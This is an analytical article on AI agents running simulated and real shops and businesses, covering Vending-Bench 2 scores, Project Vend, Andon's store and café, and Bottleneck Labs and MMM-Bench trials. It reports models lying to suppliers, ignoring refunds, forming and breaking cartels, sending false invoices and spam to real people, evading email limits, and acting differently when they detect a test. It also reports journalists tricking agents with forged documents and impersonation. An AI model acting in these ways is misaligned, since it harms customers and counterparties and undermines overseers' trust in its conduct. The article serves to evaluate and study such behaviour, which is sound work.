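Andon doesn't subtract the real cost of running the models from the simulated balance. It estimates that a year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $810 in API fees (what a developer charges for using its model) with Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. These estimates leave out the discounts that developers give for text a model has recently processed, so the actual bills may be lower. Subtracting the estimated fees would shrink Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381.

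Even Astra's fees are only about 5% of the money it made, whereas Andon's real store in San Francisco spent nearly as much on tokens as it took in. This may be partly because simulated customers don't chat with the shopkeeper or ask for strange things.

### What five runs can show

Andon's leaderboard lists Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094 and Opus 4.7 at $10,937 ± $1,181, but the table has no note defining the ± figures. They may be standard deviations, which show how much individual runs vary, or standard errors of the average. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs.

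The number of runs is also slightly unclear. The leaderboard gives averages of five runs, but in its September post Andon reports six runs for each of the three new models and gives the same number on a chart that includes older models. The difference barely affects the results below.

Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245. If the ± figures are standard errors, the standard error of that gap is:

**√(2,094² + 1,181²) ≈ $2,404**

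If they are standard deviations, dividing this by √5 gives a standard error of about $1,075. In either case, the gap is less than a quarter of its standard error, so these results can't show which model is better.

More runs would eventually settle the question, but they would be expensive. If the true difference is $245 and the ± figures are standard deviations, Andon would need about 385 runs of each model before the difference was twice its standard error. At Opus 5.5's cost of $476 per run, that is about $183,000 per model.

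For bigger gaps, it matters what the ± figures mean. Astra leads Opus 5 by $4,333. If the figures are standard deviations, that lead is about 4.1 standard errors, which would be convincing. If they are standard errors, the lead is only about 1.8 of them, and with so few runs it could plausibly be luck. Andon could resolve this by stating on its leaderboard what the figures are or, better, by publishing the result of every run.

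First place is uncertain on both readings. Carbon leads Astra by only $970, which isn't a clear lead if Carbon's runs vary about as much as Astra's. The September leaderboard also had 63 models, and the top model among that many has probably been somewhat lucky.

An average can hide an occasional very bad run, so Andon lets readers switch to the geometric mean, which for five runs is the fifth root of the product of the balances. Suppose one agent ends all five runs with $8,000, while another ends four with $10,000 and one with $100. The second has a higher average, $8,020, but a geometric mean of only about $3,980. A business owner who will run the agent just once may reasonably prefer the first.

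The same model can also do much better or worse with different settings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 made far more money at its "High" reasoning setting than at "Max". Andon's explanation is that the model wrote about five times as much reasoning at Max, so it ran out of working memory and had to compress its records more than twice as often. Each compression may have lost something the model needed later.

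### Why stronger models sometimes earn less

If Vending-Bench measured general ability, it should rank models much as a broad index does. The table compares Vending-Bench with version 5 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of skills such as programming and factual recall. The first four index scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), and Grok's comes from Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*.

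| Model | Intelligence Index | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | $16,484 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $9,235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $15,515 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34 | $10,537 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Five models are too few for a good estimate, but some of the mismatches are large. Opus 5.5 scored one point higher than Astra on the index but made about $6,300 less. Grok 4.7 scored 24 points lower than Opus 5.5 and made $1,300 more, a difference that could easily be noise.

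Tom's Hardware notes that Grok beats even Gemini 4 Carbon on knowledge work, which makes its result less surprising. A model can score low on average across nine tests and still be good at the kind of work a shopkeeper does.

A capable model can still run the shop badly, as Opus 4.8 did. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a worthless membership. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7 negotiated prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty for long periods and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. An earlier model, GPT-5.1, was similarly trusting of suppliers and paid $2.40 for a can of soda and $6 for an energy drink.

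Few of these failures come from a lack of the long-term coherence that Andon set out to measure. An agent can remember its whole plan and still overpay for soda. The bank balance is better evidence of how well a model buys stock from difficult suppliers than of how well it stays on task for a year.

According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the simulation as a test and recalled from the original paper that every product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible set-up and the businesses it dealt with as possibly fake. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than other models for the same goods. Andon attributes only part of the poor result to this caution, since Fable 5.2 was also weak at bargaining and remembering things.

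An agent that remembered the demand formula from the paper could also have set good prices without experimenting, an advantage worth 21 cents a day in the example of the cans. A model that had learned how the simulated suppliers set their prices would have a much larger advantage, so Andon has the most reason to keep that part of the simulation secret.

Fable 5.2 came 12th, which made the news, but it still earned 78% more than Fable 5.1.

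### False quotes, unpaid refunds and cartels

Andon also reads what the models write during a run and often finds misconduct. Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices.

| Model | Conduct reported | Average balance when playing alone |
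|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented quotes, ignored refund requests, joined cartels | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.5 | Quoted real prices to suppliers | $7,524 |

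The most common lie is a false price quote. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. In another, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Cartels appear in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. Agents can email and trade with each other, but Andon scores them individually. In September's four games, GPT-6 Sol had an average balance of $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. These balances depend on the opponents, so they can't be compared with balances from games with other line-ups.

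Inc. Russia describes how one cartel collapsed in July. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 wholesale, for less than $2.15. Once its rivals agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the new price. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus to be punished.

An agent can gain by breaking such a deal, even if the others soon match its price. Suppose 30 customers a day always choose the cheapest of three machines and divide equally when prices are the same. An agent that keeps to the deal sells ten drinks and makes a profit of $6.50. One that charges $2.14 sells all 30 and makes $19.20. If the others match that price the next day and it stays there, each makes $6.40. Compared with keeping to the deal, the agent that broke it has gained $12.70 on the first day and loses only 10 cents a day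 afterward. But the next agent may charge $2.13 instead, and the undercutting may continue until the price falls to the drink's cost of $1.50.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games that summer. It broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It also offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it set for them, and threatened a price war if they refused.

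Some of these comparisons rest on very few runs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large would occur about 10% of the time.

### Whether dishonesty raises the score

A lie can make money in a single negotiation. If a supplier charging $1 a can matched a false quote that was 21% lower, the agent in the earlier example would make $12.10 a day instead of $10. But the supplier might have given the same discount to an honest agent that asked firmly or threatened to leave, so the lie may not account for all of the gain.

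Refunds affect the final balance much less. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in total over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. The difference is about $108 per game, which is small compared with the thousands of dollars that agents in the Arena often finish with.

Comparing models doesn't show whether lying raises scores. Astra never lied and has the second-highest score, so a model can do very well without lying. But Astra may be a better negotiator than the others, and it might have made even more by cheating. GPT-5.5 was also honest with suppliers and made about half as much as GPT-6 Sol, which lied to them, but GPT-6 Sol is newer and probably better at most things.

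Most of the reasons Andon gives for Opus 4.8's low earnings have nothing to do with honesty, although the model looks like the best evidence that honesty reduces profits. It made much less money than Opus 4.7, and Andon found none of the deception it had seen in that model. But Opus 4.8 also paid scammers and left its machine empty, which honesty doesn't require. Only its weak bargaining might partly reflect a reluctance to bluff.

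Opus 5.5 considered joining cartels about thirty times, refused every time and earned less than Opus 5. Giving up cartels can't have lowered its balance on the main leaderboard, though, because agents there play alone and have nobody to collude with.

A proper test would run the same model many times with and without an instruction to be truthful and pay valid refunds. The difference in average balance would show how much the agent earns from dishonesty, as long as the instruction didn't also make it more cautious in other ways. There is some evidence that models would obey such an instruction. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit ban on coercion reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested.

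### The prompt and the awareness of being tested

Under Andon's published prompt, agents are "judged solely" on their balance. This isn't an instruction to lie, but it gives them good reason to think the testers will ignore everything else, including honesty. Some runs reportedly used a blunter instruction to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the balance.

The prompt describes a job managing a vending machine for a company, which weakens the defence that the models were only playing a game, like poker players who bluff. Poker players have all agreed to a game that includes bluffing. Many people given the vending machine job would pay the refunds even if their boss cared only about profit. The instruction is a fair test of how a model behaves when an employer gives it a narrow target and no rules, as real companies could easily do by accident, but a poor test of how it would behave with ordinary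 rules of conduct.

The models often know that the business isn't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It had called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered it again as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon speculates that the model may avoid what testers would easily detect rather than what would do the most harm.

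Awareness of a test can also improve a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment, done over a few days, in which Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. This fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the benchmark measured agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

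These findings are compatible if a model's behaviour depends on what it infers the testers are measuring. It may disregard customers if it infers that the testers care about the balance, but behave well if it infers that they care about its conduct. Vending-Bench now measures both, since Andon ranks models by balance and reports their lies in blog posts. A model exposed to those posts may be unable to infer which matters more to the testers.

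The problem also appears in other evaluations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, which show that the belief that it was in a test influenced a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the company's behavioural audits, up from 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for not saying whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

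Andon's researchers acknowledge that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the evidence about the models' conduct is largely anecdotal. Petersson still thinks the results matter. He argues that people generally know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that AI models reliably do.

### A market without courts or a lasting reputation

Outside a simulation, misconduct has a price even when it works at first. A lie is worth telling, in purely financial terms, only if:

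**gain from the lie > chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught**

Suppose a false quote saves a real shop 35 cents a can on 1,000 cans, or $350. If there is a 5% chance that suppliers find out and stop giving the shop credit, and losing that credit would cost $10,000, the expected cost of the lie is $500, which is more than it saves. A simulated supplier can't sue, and it stops trading when the year ends. If the expected cost is therefore close to zero, even a lie that saves a few dollars is profitable.

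Opus 5 seems to have reasoned in much this way about refunds. In one run, it decided that ignoring customers' emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. Agents in the Arena can report each other to a management address, but every report received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. In a real market, managers can go to prison for price-fixing. Opus 5 recognised that it could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later took part in similar schemes.

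Reputation can matter within a single Arena game, because a rival can refuse a new truce with an agent that broke the last one. But every game starts afresh, and the agents use human names that hide which model is behind them, so Opus 5 could break an agreement in one game without making rivals trust it less in the next.

Andon could build some of these costs into the score. The easiest would be unpaid refunds, which are debts to customers, so the simulator could subtract every valid claim from the final balance. It could also let suppliers check a quote with the firm that supposedly gave it and refuse to deal with an agent that lied. Cartels are harder, because Andon would have to decide how often a regulator catches them and how large the fine is. An agent might treat a $100 fine as a business expense, while a $10,000 fine would wipe out most of a good year's profit.

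## Project Vend and its successors: shops with real customers

Andon Labs published Vending-Bench in February 2025, and by the end of March the company was helping Anthropic run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Unlike the simulated customers, Anthropic's employees could bargain with the AI shopkeeper, and they soon found that it would give them generous deals.

### The office shop in 2025

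The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for paying. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. Customers wrote to it on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and answered questions for free. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so it never dealt directly with an outside supplier.

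Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

Claudius also gave discount codes to people who asked for them and gave away some items, including a cube, for free. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, which means a loss on anything priced less than a third above cost. When someone pointed out that employees made up about 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed, announced the end of discount codes and brought them back within days. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which would have made a profit of $85 because the six cans cost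 $15 online.

Some of Claudius's strangest behaviour would worry any employer but hardly affected the accounts, so it wouldn't show up in a profit figure. On 1 April, Claudius said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and it tried to email Anthropic's security team when employees questioned this.

Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", though it expected better tools and models to fix many of the mistakes.

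### Seven machines and a $1 Cybertruck

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. By August 2025, more than 500 people had used them and total sales had passed $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine and $28 per user. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although Andon's staff regularly helped them.

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It estimated that it had taken $40 for goods that would cost $493,345, then asked Andon for guidance and cancelled orders. In another case, people copied an Andon employee's Slack profile and got an agent to agree to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. A human had to approve the purchase, so nobody received one.

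This check is sensible, but it removes the worst losses from the results. Suppose an agent makes $100 a week in 49 weeks out of 50, and in the other week agrees to a deal that would lose $10,000. If a human blocks the deal, the agent averages a profit of $98 a week, rather than a loss of $102.

### New tools and an AI boss

Anthropic upgraded Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 for the second phase, which it described in December 2025. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep track of customers, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. It also added an agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and set sales targets, and another called Clothius, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise.

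Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The Decoder describes the business as profitable, although Anthropic joked about the business expanding abroad before it could reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the business started making money despite Cash, its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A simple requirement that Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more.

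It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the better models, because Anthropic also changed the tools, the instructions and the number of agents, and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools would have separated some of these effects, but not the effect of the change in customers' behavior.

### Customers as opponents

Anthropic lent a machine to the *Wall Street Journal* for three weeks from mid-November 2025 because it wanted new people to try to trick the agents. Joanna Stern, the journalist who looked after the machine, describes the trial in an article republished by To Vima.

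The first version of Claudius, on Sonnet 3.7, was strict while only a few colleagues used it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One sent more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it made everything free for what was meant to be a day. Another invented a company rule against charging, and Claudius cut all prices to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. It ended up more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation. According to AdExchanger's *Anthropic’s Vending Machine Goes Rogue; OpenAI Won’t Take Its Medicine* (2025), it spent more than twice its budget.

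The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, refused discounts for a while. Then a journalist produced forged minutes in which a board suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the documents and accepted them, and everything was free again. Nearly the same setup had almost eliminated loss-making weeks at Anthropic, so its success there probably depended partly on customers who had stopped trying so hard to trick it.

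Persistent customers have a large advantage over an agent that never gets tired of them or throws them out. If each message had an independent 1% chance of working, 140 messages would succeed about 76% of the time:

**1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰ ≈ 76%**

One successful trick can also cancel the profit from many ordinary sales. If the shop makes $1 from each ordinary customer and loses $500 to each successful trickster, it loses money overall once more than 1 in 501 customers is a successful trickster.

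The journalists were unusual customers because they were enjoying themselves and had nothing to lose. Most people wouldn't spend hours arguing with an AI agent to get a free bag of crisps. The journalists' trial is therefore better evidence of how well an agent resists manipulation than of how well it runs a shop for ordinary customers. But a public shop has some dishonest customers too, and they can copy a trick that works.

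A newer agent did better in June 2026, when about 25 journalists from *Fortune* asked it to buy supplies for a conference. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper and refused requests for firearms. However, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything in a rush the night before, and the supplies arrived just in time.

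### A store in San Francisco

Andon Labs opened a shop to the public on 10 April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna arranged the building work and hired two people to serve customers and stack shelves.

Luna chose odd stock, including four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). The Polish article *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that Luna ordered 1,000 paper toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put them on sale instead. Mistakes in the work schedule closed the store for several days.

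Early claims about profit conflict. Less than two weeks after the store opened, *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) quoted Backlund as saying of Luna, "now she is making a profit". At about the same time, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. Backlund may have meant only that Luna was selling goods for more than they cost.

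Andon's revenue and token figures up to 22 June make it possible to estimate a fuller result. The table assumes that two employees each worked 40 hours a week at $22 an hour, the bottom of the range that Spider's Web gives.

| Andon Market, 10 April to 22 June 2026 | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Revenue (from 4 March) | $17,194 |
| Tokens (from 4 March) | −$15,744 |
| Rent | −$18,000 |
| Wages | −$18,350 |
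| **Result before stock and other costs** | **−$34,900** |

The store would have lost about $19,000 even if its tokens and stock had been free. Doubling Luna's sales would still not have covered the rent, wages and tokens.

By September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). If sales had continued at the same rate, rent and wages alone would account for a fall of about $40,000, before any spending on stock, tokens or building work. The displayed balance therefore probably leaves out some costs.

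### A café in Stockholm

Andon's café opened in mid-April with an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). One customer paid $952 for 300 free-coffee codes that he could give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the revenue includes both payments, they account for 27% of it. The café may also have still had many of the prepaid coffees left to serve.

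By May, the café had sold just over $5,700 worth of goods but had less than $5,000 left of its original budget, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports. Some of the budget presumably went on opening costs, but Mona also wasted money. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its worst purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). These purchases may even have attracted customers, since people visit the café because an AI runs it.

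### Which way the subsidies push

Some features of these trials make an agent look like a better shopkeeper than it is, and others make it look worse.

| Feature of the trial | Effect on reported profit |
|---|---|
| The organiser pays the rent or leaves it out | Raises it |
| The organiser pays the staff without charging the shop | Raises it |
| Volunteers stock the machine | Raises it |
| The organiser buys equipment or pays for tokens | Raises it |
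| People advise the agent and block bad deals | Raises it, mainly by preventing large losses |
| News coverage brings in customers | Raises it, perhaps briefly |
| Customers buy novelties from an AI for fun | Raises it if the agent charges enough |
| Customers compete to trick the agent | Lowers it |
| Employees can get the same drinks free nearby | Lowers it |
| Customers must order through the agent | Probably lowers it |

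Labour is hard to classify as either a charged cost or uncharged help. In the first office shop, Andon told Claudius that it charged for restocking, so that cost was at least partly in the accounts. Stern stocked the *Journal*'s machine herself, and Anthropic employees did the same in New York and London. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay. Their work is uncharged help only if Luna's accounts leave out those wages.

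Subtracting wages still wouldn't show who made the decisions. Felix, a clerk at the store, told *IEEE Spectrum* that "it's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He ignores some of Luna's instructions, such as requests to check something in the back when that would leave the sales floor unattended. A sensible employee can prevent mistakes this way without anyone recording it as help.

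The cost of equipment can be just as easy to miss when calculating a shop's profit. In the second phase of Project Vend, Clothius made a profit on some tungsten cubes, which became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine. If Andon didn't charge the shop for the machine, part of that profit was a subsidy from Andon.

Rent matters most in the public store. Luna told Sherwood News that the margin on sales was supposed to cover rent and operating costs, a stricter standard than the one on the store's dashboard.

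The effect of publicity is harder to subtract. The store's website advertises its appearance on the front page of the *New York Times*, and some of the customers in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) had gone out of their way to see the AI. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna admits that curiosity brings in some customers but argues that novelty won't sustain a three-year lease. Andon could test this by publishing the share of sales from returning customers. The signs in September weren't good. Two people came in during the first hour of Felix's shift, and both left with free pins and stickers without buying anything.

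The best control would be a human manager running the same store for a few months with the same lease, staff and starting budget. Most of the subsidies would then apply to both managers, but only the AI's store would get publicity for being run by an AI.

### What the organisers want to learn

Anthropic started Project Vend to find out whether a model could work for days or weeks without human help. It considered running a small shop a good preliminary test of an AI's ability to manage and acquire money. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, saw the *Journal*'s free-for-all as a list of things to fix.

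Backlund gives a similar reason for the San Francisco store in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, saying that Andon wants to see how models behave in situations it expects to become common. Andon also uses what it learns to improve its benchmarks. The store's lead employee told Axios that the store isn't pushing sales.

These aims often conflict with measuring profit accurately. Andon Labs says people try to trick the agents running its office machines several times a day. It accepts that the trials may be less realistic as a result, because these attempts are a cheap way to find safety problems. Someone measuring a shop's normal profit would try to keep such customers out.

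Andon also has a product to promote now. In September 2026, it announced Pion, an agent designed to run any company, and opened a waiting list. Andon describes Pion as a way to run more experiments, but the company will presumably also benefit if people believe that agents can run businesses well.

### Real shops and simulated ones

The closest comparison with Vending-Bench is between successive versions of Claude Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money on average in the original simulation, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money in Anthropic's office. The difference is weak evidence about the models, because the simulated customers couldn't ask for a discount.

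Agents also fail differently in the simulation and the real shop. Weak agents in the simulation often pay suppliers too much, whereas Claudius charged its customers too little. Of the two settings, only Vending-Bench 2 has dishonest suppliers and only the first office shop had charming customers, so an agent that did well in one could easily fail in the other.

Petersson told *Fortune* in June 2026 that the office vending machine was doing so well that "I don't actually think humans can do much better". Andon estimates that a good strategy in its simulation would make nearly four times as much as the best model has made. Both could be true, since an office fridge has few customers and little room for improvement, but the article gives no results from humans doing the same job to support his claim.

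The simulation and the real shop differed most on refunds. Claude Opus 5 ignored refund requests in the simulation to save money, while Seymour Cash tripled refunds in the real shop. Anthropic thinks the shop's agents were too generous because they were trained to be helpful. Opus 5 may be less generous in general, or it may have ignored the requests because its prompt stated that only the balance mattered and its customers weren't real. Anthropic could test this by having Opus 5 run the real shop with the Vending-Bench prompt and checking whether it gives refunds.

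## Agents told to start a real business: Bottleneck Labs and Make Me a Million-Bench

People chose the kind of business that Claudius, Luna and Mona each ran. In the second half of 2026, Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs gave agents less money and a few days at most, and let them decide what to sell in all but the first trial. None of the businesses made a profit.

### One app and 24 hours

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a July 2026 trial in which the small company put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users. The agent, called Saul, had 24 hours, $350, a Mac, an email address and unlimited tokens. Its prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

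Saul gained five users and no new revenue. Bottleneck's headline put the loss at $447, but Saul's cash fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50. The other $347.50 was probably spent on computing, which Bottleneck included in the losses for its next trial. That would be about $1.08 per million input tokens, roughly a tenth of the rate in the next trial, so Bottleneck may have received large discounts for repeated text or counted tokens differently. Each new user cost about $89 if the $447 figure is right, or about $20 if only cash is counted.

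The $99.50 matches the price of a campaign that Saul set up on TestFi, a service that finds people to test apps. Saul ordered 50 testers at $1.99 each to raise the number of users, and gave them an incentive to pay for the app. This is a very simple form of gaming, because any sales to the testers would have looked like demand for GutCheck even though Saul had paid for the customers.

Saul spent much of the day looking for somewhere to advertise. Bot detectors kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. One of its payment cards didn't work because of a fault that Bottleneck hadn't tested for. Saul also lost three of its 24 hours when its web browser used up the computer's memory. A human founder could have got past most of these obstacles in minutes, so the result may reflect how well websites keep bots out more than it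 reflects Saul's commercial judgement.

The founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome helped with one of them. Saul asked him for permission to promote the app on the group's forum. He agreed, and when a bot check blocked Saul, he agreed to post the message himself, presumably without pay.

In the last 12 hours, Saul changed the app's price six times, starting with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ending by making the app free. This was a bad way to make money but a reasonable way to gain users, and the goal in the prompt was growth, with no mention of profit. In its headline, Bottleneck therefore judged Saul by a measure that wasn't in the prompt.

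### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) reports a larger trial with a clearer instruction: "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Seven models each had 72 hours, $300, a Mac, a bank account, email and an account with the payment company Stripe. They had to come up with their own businesses.

The agents' combined cash fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20. They had no revenue apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Computing cost about another $2,800, which made up almost 90% of the total loss but was not reflected in the agents' bank accounts.

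The agents' ideas hardly had a chance to succeed or fail. Only 11 genuine visitors saw any of the seven businesses. If 4% of visitors to a good online shop buy something, a good shop with 11 visitors would still make no sales about 64% of the time:

**0.96¹¹ ≈ 64%**

The lack of revenue shows that the agents were bad at finding customers, but it is very weak evidence about whether anyone wanted what they were selling.

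Nearly every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial. Muse, Meta's model, slept for more than 40 consecutive hours of the 72. If the score includes computing costs, an agent with no promising ideas should stop, because a sleeping agent uses no tokens. Computing cost an average of $400 per agent, more than each agent's starting money.

### Spam and false invoices

The agents that looked for customers mostly did so by email, and the seven agents sent 2,797 messages in total. Grok set up a service called ApplyBoost that rewrote people's CVs. It collected about 780 email addresses from discussions on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, where people had advertised for work. One of these people complained publicly of getting about three emails a day from ApplyBoost.

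All this email brought in no money. Assuming ten seconds per message, it also took up nearly eight hours of strangers' time, which the score doesn't count.

Qwen 3.8, under the name Quinn, offered to check public software projects for faults and sent the owners free reports, but then ran into limits on how many emails it could send. It bought a subscription to a second email service, which temporarily blocked it after another 113 messages. Quinn then noticed that Stripe emails every invoice to the customer, so it sent 50 people invoices of $49 to $599 for detailed reports they hadn't ordered. It considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action".

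Quinn's invoices came to $12,350. Grok used the same method to get around its own email limit and billed strangers for another $81, bringing the total to $12,431. When Bottleneck found out, it halted both agents and cancelled every invoice, so nobody knows how many people would have paid.

Quinn's average invoice was for $247, while the seven agents spent an average of $51 in cash. If just one person in 50 had paid without checking, Quinn would probably have finished first, with a profit before computing costs and the only revenue in the trial. In a test this short, the proceeds of a false invoice can count towards the result without the refund, because the victim might not ask for the money back until weeks after the 72 hours are over.

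Two of the seven agents turned to false invoices within three days, when their instructions were to make money and nobody had prohibited such invoices. Each model ran only once, so the trial doesn't show that Qwen is more likely than the others to send them. GPT-6 Sol had similarly lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench, but Quinn's invoices went to real people.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs tried a more careful version in December 2026 with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, which asks AI models to think of their own businesses and make as much profit as possible. The name recalls Suleyman's $1 million proposal, but the test has no fixed target. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each.

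The businesses in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* opened on 30 November (Faisal, 2026). Every agent had a bank account, a debit card, Stripe, web hosting, email and a browser, and could start other agents to help it. Andon banned cold outreach (contacting people who haven't asked to hear from the business). Refunds had to be easy, and products had to arrive within 24 hours. The agents couldn't sell anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot.

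The press figures agree with the results that Andon lists for the 15 businesses.

| Model | Loss of each business | Average loss | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | 1 | $128 |

All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Those customers were looking for a product and probably didn't know that an AI ran the business, so their payments are better evidence of real demand than payments from Anthropic's employees or the tourists in Andon's store. Fable mainly sold funeral programmes and the reports that builders need for energy-code permits.

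The agents' independence is less clear. Faisal says that the rules allowed no human help, but also that Astra made 21 requests for it and that Neon itself did tasks that the other models sent to a human. If someone at Andon carried out those tasks, the agents received help they weren't charged for.

The businesses ran on Pion, which Andon is promoting, and Andon's main customers are AI labs, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. But all 15 businesses lost money, which doesn't help Andon promote Pion, so the main finding is easier to believe.

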